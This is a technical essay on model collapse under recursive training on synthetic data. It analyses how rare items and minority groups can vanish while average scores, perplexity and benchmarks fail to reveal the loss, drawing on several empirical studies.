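A stored set of human data protects only the items it contains. Suppose a developer stores 10,000 human documents and reuses them in every generation. An item that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 documents has a 63% chance of being in the set and therefore reaching every model, but if it is missing, the set never supplies it. If the developer instead collects 10,000 new human documents for each generation, the item has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in five generations. New documents can also contain words and facts that are newer than the stored set.

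*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested both fixed and fresh real data. In one experiment, each generation of an image generator trained on the same full set of face photographs, plus synthetic faces from every earlier generation. The quality and diversity of the generated faces still declined, though more slowly than without any photographs. In separate experiments with bell curves and handwritten digits, adding fresh real data stopped the decline. Long-run quality then depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data, not on the quality of the first model.

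The fixed-data result appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse". In the face experiment, the generated images' distance from the real photographs doubled by about the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any lasting increase as a failure, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only an increase without limit. For rare items, the diversity measurement is more informative than either definition because it shows how much of the range of real photographs the generated images cover. That coverage fell even though all the real photographs stayed in the training set.

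### Why results about average error can't settle the matter

Most studies of how much real data is needed measure average error on real test data. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test error on its own, their share explained 34%, and both effects were statistically significant. The count was therefore the better predictor, but the share still mattered, so the result supports a weaker claim than the count rule Gilestro cites it for. Some training sets with only real examples gave better results than mixtures with ten times as many real examples.

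A small amount of synthetic data reduced the error when there were 1,024 or fewer real examples, but almost always increased it when there were more. The experiment covered one round of training on synthetic data, so it does not show what would accumulate over successive generations of models. An average over the whole test set also can't reveal whether any particular rare item survived.

The most pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They analysed regression, in which a model learns to predict a number, on a mixture of real and synthetic data. If the synthetic data follows a slightly wrong rule, it adds an error that more data can't remove. When data is plentiful, this extra error is approximately

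$$\zeta \approx a^2 D,$$

where $a$ is the synthetic share of the data and $D$ is the extra error from training on synthetic data alone. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets stop improving the model.

Under the formula, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of only one ten-thousandth of $D$, while a share of 50% adds a quarter of $D$. The extra error is zero if the synthetic data follows the same rule as the real data. As with a filter, the share matters because the synthetic data has a systematic bias, which a larger sample repeats. But $\zeta$ is an average squared error, so the result does not determine which items a model loses or whether it loses any.

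Evidence from larger-scale pretraining is more encouraging, though it also concerns averages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that mixing natural text with rephrased synthetic text could make test error fall substantially faster over one round of training. Models trained on mixtures with synthetic textbooks, which a model writes from scratch, had notably higher error on some types of text, especially when there was little data. This fits the distinction between rewriting a human document, which can preserve its rare facts, and generating text freely.

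### Whether the optimistic case covers the tail

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the most alarming forecasts of model collapse rest on unrealistic conditions. They examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Some concern average error on real data, while others concern lost variety, missing rare data or invented content, so a study can find collapse under one definition and not under another.

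In one example from the early theory of model collapse, a lineage of models repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own samples. The curve becomes narrower, so its tails disappear. Its distance from the original curve also grows without limit, but only because its centre moves at random. Someone who saw only the growing distance might wrongly attribute it to the missing tails.

They think realistic studies should assume that computing power and datasets grow, data quality improves, and synthetic data accumulates alongside human data. They accept that the human share is falling but leave open whether it will approach zero. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. The experiments on accumulation support this forecast, as does the fact that no major developer discards all its human data between models.

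They also argue that total collapse is too slow to matter. They estimate that with about a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. Their formula for the time to collapse multiplies the number of samples by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. The formula overstates this time when there are many items, since the older genetic result gives at most about $2n$ generations, but their conclusion still holds.

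Rare items can vanish long before total collapse, so this reassurance does not extend to them. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that "real tail data and modes will be lost" (modes are distinct clusters in the data), but consider it unclear how many and how quickly. As far as they know, researchers have connected the choice between replacing and accumulating data only to average error, not to other kinds of collapse.

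Realistic training conditions could help or harm rare items. Larger datasets contain more copies of them, and a stored archive of human text keeps old items available. But improving data quality usually means stricter filtering, which can remove a dialect or an unusual subject no matter how much data there is. The optimistic case is therefore convincing for average performance, but it does not establish that small groups will stay represented.

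### Recovering lost items from other lineages

Human data is not the only source of a lost item. If one company's models have lost a fact, another company's may still have it. Suppose each of $N$ lineages retains a given rare item with probability $q$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between lineages, from 0 if their losses are independent to 1 if they lose the same items. Gilestro gives the probability that at least one lineage still has the item as

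$$\rho q + (1-\rho)\left(1-(1-q)^N\right).$$

After ten generations of pure drift, an item that starts with one copy has a 16% chance of surviving in any one lineage. The chance that at least one of ten lineages retains it is 83% if the lineages are independent, 49% if they have a correlation of 0.5, and still 16% if all ten use the same filter and lose exactly the same items. Other lineages are therefore a better safeguard against drift than against shared selection.

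Mixing the lineages' outputs does not recover much. Suppose only one of ten models still writes injera recipes, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 recipes. A batch of 100 recipes from one randomly chosen model has about a 1% chance of including injera, and a batch of 100 from all ten together has almost the same chance. The mixture always includes the right model but dilutes its injera recipes tenfold, and Gilestro proves that these two effects cancel out for very rare items. To do better, a developer needs a larger batch or a way to find out which model still produces the item.

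Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested how well abilities spread between models. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same collection of books, adding science questions for one and school mathematics for the other. In each of 15 generations, both models then trained on a mixture of their initial data and text that they had generated.

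When half the data was generated, the science model and the mathematics model each improved on the other's task. For OPT-350m, which has 350 million parameters, the science model's error on mathematics fell from 3.1 to 1.8, and the mathematics model's error on science fell from 5.1 to 3.5. Performance on their original tasks barely changed. When all the data was generated, the models still improved on each other's tasks but got worse at their own. Larger models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

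The models' answers also became more alike. In the Llama experiment where half the data was generated, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means identical in meaning. If this continued, models that exchange data would increasingly have the same gaps, making them less useful as backups for one another.

This experiment shows that one model can pass an entire skill to another, which is much easier than recovering a rare item. Each new training set had 12,500 examples, about a quarter of them from the other model, and the generated text began with prompts from that model's own question set. A fact that appears once in 10,000 of that model's outputs would have had only about a 27% chance of appearing in a given training set.

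A lost item can also be recovered only while some source still contains it. In Gilestro's simulation, a lineage that adopted its own impoverished output as its new standard of real data never regained the lost items, whatever data it received afterwards. Something similar could happen if a developer used a current model to filter human documents for quality, since the model might reject documents on subjects it had lost.

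## What an average score can say about a small group

A developer can restore a lost item only after noticing that it is missing. The usual check on a new model is its average score on a test, and simple arithmetic shows how much of a small group's decline can appear in that score.

### How gains elsewhere cancel a loss

Suppose a group makes up a share $s$ of a test's questions. If a model answers a fraction $G$ of the group's questions correctly and a fraction $M$ of all the others, its average score is

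$$A = (1-s)M + sG .$$

The largest groups dominate an average score. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) points this out for survey answers simulated by language models.

A test might have 10,000 questions about bread, of which 200, or 2%, are about injera. A model answers 80% of the injera questions and 90% of the others correctly, for an average of 89.8%. Its successor answers only 40% of the injera questions correctly, which lowers the average by $0.02 \times 40 = 0.8$ points. But if the successor also answers 91% of the other questions correctly, the average rises by 0.98 points, to just under 90%. The successor gets 80 more injera questions wrong, but 98 more of the other questions right.

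If a group makes up a share $s$ of the questions and its score falls by $d$ points, the average stays the same when the score on the other questions rises by $sd/(1-s)$ points. For the injera questions, this rise is 0.82 points. For a group with 0.1% of the questions whose score falls from 80% to zero, it is 0.08 points. Gains between models are often far larger, such as the 11 points that NVIDIA's synthetic exercises added on GPQA. Changes in two groups can also offset each other. In one test in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), a measure of stereotyping rose for men, fell for women and hardly changed overall.

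### Sampling error

A test is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so its average has a margin of error. With $N$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}},$$

a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends developers report beside every score. For 10,000 questions and 90% accuracy it is 0.3 points. If two models with this accuracy each take a different test of that size, the standard error of their difference is about 0.42 points, and the scores must differ by about 0.83 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. The 0.8-point cost of the injera failure would narrowly miss, even if nothing else had changed.

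Developers can detect smaller differences by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and derived the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. Here that is 0.3 points, so a difference of 0.6 points would be significant.

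Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. The improvement can be greater for closely related models, such as a parent and child in a lineage.

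Pairing would make the injera failure obvious if nothing else had changed. Losing 80 correct answers on 10,000 questions lowers the average by 0.8 points, about nine times the standard error of the difference (0.09 points). Once the 98 improved answers are included, however, the average rises by 0.18 points with a standard error of 0.13, and a developer would conclude that the models perform about equally well. A larger test would only measure the rise in the average more precisely.

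Published margins of error are often too small. Questions that share a passage or are translations of each other are not independent. Miller found that accounting for this dependence nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and tripled it on DROP, a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that reported standard errors are typically 40 to 60% too small. If the correct standard error for the bread test were 0.6 points instead of 0.3, even a paired comparison could miss a 0.8-point drop.

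Some developers reduce noise by testing at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. Miller advises against this because it can bias the score or increase the remaining noise. Testing this way can also hide the early stages of a loss. The probability of the correct answer to an injera question could fall from 90% to 51% without changing the score, because the correct answer would still be the most probable one. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers directly, Miller recommends scoring the probability of the correct option, which would show the decline.

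### The bounds on a group's score

Someone who knows only the average and the group's share can still work out the possible range of $G$. Rearranging the formula gives $G = [A-(1-s)M]/s$. Since $M$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1-A}{s}\right) \;\le\; G \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{A}{s}\right).$$

At the lower limit, as many of the model's errors as possible fall on the group's questions. Social scientists call this calculation the method of bounds. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) credit it to Duncan and Davis, who published it in 1953 as a way to study individuals when only totals are available. The bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower range follows from the same information.

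If the average is 95% and the group's share is 5%, the group's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%, because the lower limit is $1 - 0.05/0.05 = 0$. If the average is 99%, the group's accuracy must be at least 80%.

| Average score | Lowest possible score, group with 20% of the test | Group with 5% | Group with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 80% | 0% |
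| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An average therefore guarantees a group a score above zero only when the total error rate is smaller than the group's share of the test. This condition is difficult to meet on a hard test. The model that scored 41.9% on GPQA got 58.1% of the questions wrong, so it could have missed every question in any group that makes up less than 58.1% of the test.

If a model does no better on a rare group than on the rest, the group's score $G$ cannot exceed the average $A$. This assumption lowers the upper limit on $G$ but leaves the lower limit unchanged, so it does not rule out any of the poor results that are the concern.

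Separate scores for each part of a test are more informative about a small group than one overall average. Suppose a test has 9,000 general questions, 100 of them from the group, and 1,000 specialised questions, 400 of them from the group. The group's questions make up 5% of the test, so a model could get them all wrong and still average 90%. But if the developer reports that the model scored 90% on each part, at most 100 of the specialised answers are wrong. The model must then have answered at least 300 of the group's 400 specialised questions correctly, which is 60% of the group's 500 questions.

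Even with many parts, the bounds can remain too wide to be useful. Elzayn and colleagues used county totals to study how Covid-19 vaccination differed between Democrats and Republicans in the United States. The method of bounds could not rule out equal rates for the two parties. They got useful ranges, 61 to 81% for Democrats and 33 to 56% for Republicans, only by assuming that differences between the parties within a county ran in the same direction as differences between more and less partisan counties. They supported this assumption with about a million individual records. A developer making a similar assumption about a model would also need some scores for individual groups to justify it.

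### The worst-off group of a given size

The bounds also apply to groups that nobody has defined. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a model could perform on any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. They rank cases by expected error and average that error over the worst fraction $\alpha$. Financial analysts use the same quantity, the conditional value-at-risk, to measure how bad an investment's worst outcomes are.

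If the ranking used the actual right and wrong answers, the worst group would include errors before any correct answers, so its error rate would be $\min(1, (1-A)/\alpha)$, which is the lower bound again. Li and colleagues instead estimate each case's expected error from recorded attributes, such as a patient's age and race or the length of a prompt. The result is usually less pessimistic, because the cases in a group must now share something recorded besides the model's mistakes. In a test of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

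A developer can also set a maximum acceptable error rate and calculate how large a group must be for the average to guarantee that its error rate is within that limit. If the limit is 20%, an average accuracy of 95% is enough only for groups with at least 25% of the data, and an average of 99% for groups with at least 5%. Useful attributes can lower this threshold. The method needs no list of groups, but it can't detect a problem among speakers of a dialect if no recorded attribute distinguishes them.

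### When the group drops out of the test

Changing the test can raise a model's average score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 90% on 95% of the questions and 60% on the remaining 5%, which belong to a small group. Its average is 88.5%. Removing the group's questions raises the average to 90%. If the model scores $G$ on the group's questions and $M$ on the rest, reducing the group's share from $s$ to $s'$ raises the average by $(s-s')(M-G)$, so the worse the model does on the group, the more the average rises.

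In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the mix of questions affects scores on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They clustered questions that a model treated similarly, then removed some from overrepresented clusters. Scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions on which performance was even across clusters. Scores shifted substantially, often by statistically significant amounts, on PubMedQA, a biomedical test on which performance was less even.

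Many groups are missing from tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) surveyed 51 benchmarks covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests in a median of 14 task categories. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically had tests for only one to three tasks, all in a single benchmark, and almost none had tests of safety or toxicity. On most tests the share $s$ for these languages is zero, so losing them does not change the score.

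In recursive training, a group can disappear from the model and the test together. If a developer writes each generation's test by sampling questions from the current model, and that model has lost injera, the test will contain no questions about it. Ratings of a model's own output can also hide the loss. If raters give injera recipes lower marks than wheat recipes, a model that stops writing injera recipes gets a higher average rating. For this reason, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) favours measures that separate the quality of generated samples from how much of the real variety they cover, and recommends checking both for each group.

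Scoring the group separately does not fully solve the problem. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that group scores can be invalid when selection has made the test data unrepresentative. Suppose a model gets 200 of a group's 500 questions wrong, and someone deletes those 200 because they look like labelling errors. The group's score then rises from 60% to 100%.

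### Averages that penalise lost items more heavily

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally. Log loss, the measure behind perplexity, instead penalises a model according to how improbable it considered what actually occurred. If items have true probabilities $p_i$ and the model assigns them $q_i$, the average log loss is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i ,$$

in units called nats, and perplexity is $e^L$.

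If the model gives an item that can occur a probability of exactly zero, the log loss is infinite. This looks like an ideal alarm for a lost item, and for a learner that copies frequencies exactly it would be one, provided the item occurs in the test. But language models convert their internal scores into probabilities with a function that never gives exactly zero. If a model cuts an item's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one in a trillion, the item is gone for all practical purposes. The log loss rises by

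$$0.0001 \times \ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.0018 \text{ nats}.$$

The first fine-tuned model in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues had a perplexity of 34, which would rise to 34.06. A 0.2% improvement on everything else would cancel that increase.

Log loss is much better at revealing the disappearance of many items. If the probabilities of 1,000 such items, together 10% of the distribution, all fell to one in a trillion, perplexity would rise nearly sixfold. A large rise in perplexity can therefore indicate that much of the tail has gone, but steady perplexity does not show that a particular item or small group has survived.

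In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured how accurately language models estimate the probabilities of individual sequences, which perplexity averages over. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language with known probabilities. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language, which amounts to one generation of recursive training. The new models underestimated the probability of most of 500,000 fresh sequences, and the underestimate was worse for rarer ones. The models also tended to overestimate the probability of garbled sequences. More training data reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it.

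This method suits recursive training because the developer usually has the parent model and can compute the probability it assigns to any sequence. Comparing the parent and child models on rare sequences alone would reveal a change that overall perplexity dilutes.

### Averages over groups

A macro-average calculates a score for each group and then averages those scores with equal weight. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a test of questions whose evidence can be in several languages, uses one over languages:

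$$\frac{S_1 + S_2 + \cdots + S_K}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of languages and $S_j$ is the average score on the questions in language $j$. It also recommends a balanced average over pairs of question and evidence languages, so that common pairs don't mask rare ones. *CommonLID* (2026), a test of systems that identify the language of web text, uses macro-averages for the same reason. Developers use such systems to sort training data, so poor accuracy on a small language can lead to poor training data for it.

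If the bread test had only two groups, injera and everything else, the macro-average would fall from 85% to 65.5%, even though the ordinary average rises. The macro-average becomes less sensitive to a loss in one group as the number of groups grows. With 100 equally weighted kinds of bread, a 40-point fall for injera would lower the macro-average by only 0.4 points, half as much as it lowers the ordinary average, where injera has a 2% share.

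A worst-group score reports only the lowest group result, so better results in other groups don't dilute it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes an image model that identified hair colour in celebrity photographs with 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in its worst group. Kutzner and colleagues recommend reporting the worst group's score beside the average and choosing the groups before looking at the results.

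However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 100 groups and the test has 50 questions for each, the lowest score will be around 66%. The worst-group score also won't change if another group's score falls but stays above it.

Macro-averages and worst-group scores require someone to label the questions by group. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by using the model's own predictions to cluster the questions. Their measure, Harmony, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when performance is more even across clusters. But it weights each cluster by size, so a small group has little effect on the score. Suppose a model is equally accurate on 20 clusters, and 19 of them are equal in size and together make up 98% of the test. If the model fails completely on the remaining 2%, Harmony falls only from 0.996 to 0.983. The procedure also divides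 a test into at most 20 clusters, so a very small group may not get its own.

### What a scaling curve can add

A series of scores can contain information that no single score does. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how test error changes as developers train on more model output. Error normally falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as the training set grows. They showed that the curve flattens if the output lacks the tail.

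In the simplest case, the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. The learner answers correctly for every item in its training data and fails on all others, so its test error is the probability that a random item from the original distribution is missing from that data. With $T$ training samples, the learner has typically seen the items with probabilities above about $1/T$, which are the first $T^{1/\beta}$ items. The remaining items have a combined probability of about $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$.

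Now suppose the training data comes from a model that produces only the $k$ most common items. However much of it the learner sees, it never encounters the others, whose combined probability is about $k^{-(\beta-1)}$. The test error is therefore

$$E_{\text{test}} \asymp T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)},$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to a constant factor. The first term shrinks as the data grows, but the second is a floor. The curve becomes flat once $T$ exceeds about $k^\beta$.

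For $\beta = 3/2$ and a tail cut after the 1,000 most common items, the error rates work out as follows.

| Training samples | Error with original data | Error with the tail cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 2.4% |

At 10,000 samples the two learners have the same score, although one of them can never learn anything beyond the first 1,000 items. At 100,000 samples, that learner's error of 2.6% could just as well come from training on about 50,000 samples of original data. The difference becomes clear only at 1,000,000 samples, where the error has barely changed when it should have halved.

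The cut can also be unintentional. If the parent model copied frequencies from $T_0$ samples, it lacks most items beyond about the $T_0^{1/\beta}$-th, and the floor is about $T_0^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. Generating far more text than the parent trained on therefore brings little improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that the floor rises in proportion to the number of generations. That is probably too pessimistic for pure drift, since the items at risk in later generations are mostly already rare. For exact copying with $\beta = 3/2$, the line-of-descent calculation gives a missing share after ten generations that is about 1.8 times the share after one, whereas proportional growth would make it ten times.

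Low-temperature decoding makes rare items rarer without removing them, so the error keeps falling as data grows, but more slowly. If the tail's exponent changes from $\beta$ to $\beta'$, the error falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta'}$, where $T$ is the amount of data. The paper describes $\beta'$ as smaller than $\beta$, but a thinner tail and a slower decline both require $\beta'$ to be larger. For example, a temperature of 0.8 raises an exponent of 1.5 to 1.875, and ten times as much data divides the error by about 1.8, compared with 2.2 at the original exponent.

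Dohmatob and colleagues found flattened curves in trained networks too. They taught a network to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, a task where networks learn new divisors in sudden bursts. When they trained a network on another network's answers, its progress tapered off and it did not learn some divisors that a network trained on original data had learned. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model, on Wikipedia text that the previous generation had written, and the curve became flatter over several generations. They sampled this text at a temperature of 0.9 and excluded the least likely words at each step, so selection probably caused much of the damage.

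Mixing in original data ends the plateau, but this can take a long time. If a fraction $\pi$ of the training samples is original, the error starts to fall again once $T$ reaches about $k^\beta/\pi$. With a cut after 1,000 items and 1% original data, that is about 3.2 million samples, about 32,000 of them original. This agrees with Gilestro's rule that an item with frequency $p$ needs about $1/p$ human samples, since the first missing items have frequencies of roughly $k^{-\beta}$. A developer who stopped at one million samples might wrongly conclude that the human data was useless. In the Llama experiment, including a random 2% of original text in each generation greatly reduced the damage.

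The theory also covers developers who buy data only from the tail. To avoid a floor, the new data must begin almost exactly where the model's output ends. If it begins much further out, the items in the gap still create a floor. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore call such data worthless, which is true of the curve's eventual shape but overstated as practical advice. With $\beta = 3/2$, buying everything rarer than the 2,000th item would lower the floor from 2.4% to about 0.7%.

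A curve can flatten even when no tail is missing. In a version of the theory with limited memory, the curve also flattens if the model is too small, and wrong answers in the test's key would have the same effect. To rule out these causes, a developer can train the same model on increasing amounts of original data and see whether the resulting curve keeps falling. Both curves must be measured on a fixed test from the original distribution, and each point requires a separate training run.

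The comparison takes more data when the missing group is smaller. A missing group that makes up 0.1% of the test raises the floor by at most 0.1 points. In the example with $\beta = 3/2$, the error from original data falls to that level only after about 800 million samples.

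## Experiments that tracked averages and minority groups together

A rising average score can hide a large loss in a small group. The most direct test of whether this happens in practice comes from Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They repeatedly trained a language model on biographies it had written. In each generation, they measured the model's average performance and how much better it recognised one gender than the other in each profession.

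### Five generations of biographies

The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, and Bias in Bios, a collection of human-written professional biographies labelled by gender and occupation. They drew 27,752 biographies from the collection, about 990 for each of 28 professions, without balancing men and women within a profession. After a first round of training on these biographies, the model wrote a synthetic set of the same size. The next model trained on that set, and so on for five generations.

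The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In seeded writing, it received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so on average about 52% of the text was synthetic. In few-shot writing, it saw three human biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. The researchers also trained the models in two ways. Under recursion, each generation continued training the previous model. Under regeneration, the previous model supplied the text, but the new model started again from the same initial weights. Combining the writing and training methods gave four lineages. The researchers also trained a control model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

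The test used about 19,600 human biographies that the models had not trained on. For each one, the model chose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The researchers then calculated the true positive rate for each profession $c$, which is the share of its members that the model labelled correctly, separately for men and women. They combined the differences into one number:

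$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}.$$

Squaring stops a gap that favours men in one profession from cancelling a gap that favours women in another. It also gives the largest gaps the most weight.

| Model | Accuracy on biographies | Gender gap | MMLU | Perplexity on its own training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any biographies | 83.37 | 10.32 | 44.38 | – |
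| After one round on human biographies | 80.05 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 16.07 |
| Seeded recursion, generation 5 | 77.38 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 10.55 |
| Few-shot recursion, generation 5 | 71.66 | 13.45 | 24.63 | 11.30 |
| Seeded regeneration, generation 5 | 77.96 | 17.92 | 39.14 | 15.64 |
| Few-shot regeneration, generation 4 | 83.36 | 19.66 | 39.42 | 14.47 |
| Human biographies only, five rounds | 74.28 | 12.57 | 34.57 | 12.01 |

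Under seeded recursion, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points while perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55. Proskurina and colleagues call this pattern fairness collapse and argue that bias grows before the usual measures show a model getting worse.

### What the averages measured

The fall in perplexity only weakly supports that argument. The researchers computed it on each generation's own training text, so the text changed along with the model. Models tend to generate predictable text, and a model trained on predictable text will usually have a low perplexity on it. Perplexity also fell in the control, to 12.01, as the model trained repeatedly on the same human biographies. Only perplexity on a fixed set of unseen human text could show whether the models were improving.

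The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as law, medicine and science, did fall under seeded recursion, from 42.14 to 32.08. At least one average therefore got worse along with the gender gap. But the control suggests that synthetic data caused little of this decline. The control model scored 34.57 after five rounds of training on human biographies. The seeded lineage scored 33.82 at generation 4, after one round on human text and four on synthetic text. Most of the decline probably came from training a small model on nothing but biographies.

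These two models differed far more in the gender gap, which was 12.57 points for the control and 20.37 for the seeded lineage. Yet the seeded model was more accurate on the biographies, at 81.93% against 74.28%. A developer who compared only average scores would have found little difference on MMLU and a clear advantage for synthetic data on the biography task.

After one synthetic generation, the gap had widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four lineages, while MMLU had fallen by at most 1.6 points. This is the study's best evidence that group differences can give an early warning, although a point on one scale is not equivalent to a point on the other.

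With few-shot recursion, by contrast, the gap rose to 18.82 points in generation 2, then fell to 13.45 by generation 5, close to its starting value. By then accuracy had fallen to 71.66% and the MMLU score was about what guessing would give on four-option questions. A model that guesses treats men and women alike, so a gap can close because the model has become worse for everyone.

Few-shot regeneration is the clearest case of average accuracy improving while the gap between groups widened. By generation 4, accuracy had risen from 80.05% to 83.36%, and the gap had grown from 13.18 to 19.66 points. Both measures come from the same fixed set of human biographies, so changes in the test cannot explain the result. The original Qwen model, before it had seen any of the biographies, had almost the same accuracy as generation 4 (83.37%) but a gap of only 10.32 points.

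The four lineages produced 20 models trained on synthetic text. All 20 had a wider gap than the model they started from, and eight were also more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and the gap is about 0.55 across the 20 models, so the more accurate ones tended to treat men and women less equally. The correlation drops to about 0.40 without the least accurate model.

### Which professions widened the gap

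Physicians and attorneys account for about two thirds of the rise in the squared gaps in the few-shot regeneration lineage. In generation 4 the model recognised male physicians 52 percentage points more often than female ones, and male attorneys 45 points more often. The alternative labels were "nurse" for physicians and "paralegal" for attorneys, so the model was assigning many of the women to the stereotypically female occupation.

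The researchers reported the gap between men and women for each profession but not the separate rates, so a wider gap does not by itself prove that women's results got worse. For physicians in generation 4, though, the gap was so large that the model recognised at most 48% of the women, even if it recognised every male physician.

The size of these changes is uncertain because the researchers ran each lineage once and gave no error bars. The physician gap was 8 points in generation 3, 52 in generation 4 and 17 in generation 5. The test averaged 700 biographies per profession, so its sampling error is unlikely to explain such swings, and the training itself must have been unstable. There are also fewer than 20 independent results. For the first few-shot generation, the gaps under recursion and regeneration are identical in almost every profession, which suggests they came from the same model.

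Even so, the overall widening is probably real. If the physician gap in generation 4 had been the same as in generation 5, the combined gap would still have been about 17.4 points, while the control's gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 in all five rounds. But there is too little evidence to rank the four procedures or to say how quickly the gap grows.

Drift is a poor explanation for these results, because the gap did not depend on how rare a group was. Women made up about half of the physicians. Men were only about 9% of the nurses, and under seeded recursion the gap in favour of female nurses grew from 9 to 43 points. But women were only about 10% of the rappers, and there the gap shrank from 15 to 5 points. A bias in the learner that each generation reinforced fits this pattern better than chance does.

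The other measures of bias gave mixed results. The score on SoFA, a test of how strongly a model associates stereotypes with particular groups, rose from 0.509 to 1.020 under seeded recursion. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a similar one, the share of stereotypical choices rose at first but ended slightly below its starting value.

The experiment also couldn't show a profession disappearing, because every synthetic set contained the same number of biographies for each profession. The closest it came to showing the loss of rare items was a single example, a human biography of a dietitian who taught Pilates and had studied the Mediterranean diet in Italy. Given the biography's opening words, later generations produced generic clinical careers with none of these details.

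### When a whole group disappeared

In an earlier study, *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) did record the disappearance of a group. They ran lineages of image classifiers and lineages of image generators. In a classifier lineage, each model learned from the labels its predecessor had given to generated images.

In one set of experiments, the researchers coloured images of digits to create a majority and a minority group. Over 40 generations, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 10 to 15% and the differences between the groups increased. With FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by race, age and gender, the classifiers had to identify gender. Their accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the largest difference in accuracy between groups grew by about 10 percentage points.

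The damage was worse when the image generators also formed a lineage. With the celebrity photographs of CelebA, the minority gender's share of the generated faces fell to 0% within ten generations, and accuracy fell by 15%. With FairFace, the generated images kept their balance of groups but deteriorated badly, so a group can keep its share of a model's output even when quality collapses.

When the models trained entirely on synthetic data, the average and the minority group declined together, so anyone who followed accuracy on the original data would have known that something was wrong. The decline was much slower when half the data was real.

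However, accuracy was misleading when Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. Measured this way, accuracy was close to 100% and fairness was nearly perfect. Small changes can accumulate without showing up in such a comparison. If each classifier reproduces 99% of its predecessor's labels and no error is reversed, only 67% of the labels are still correct after 40 generations.

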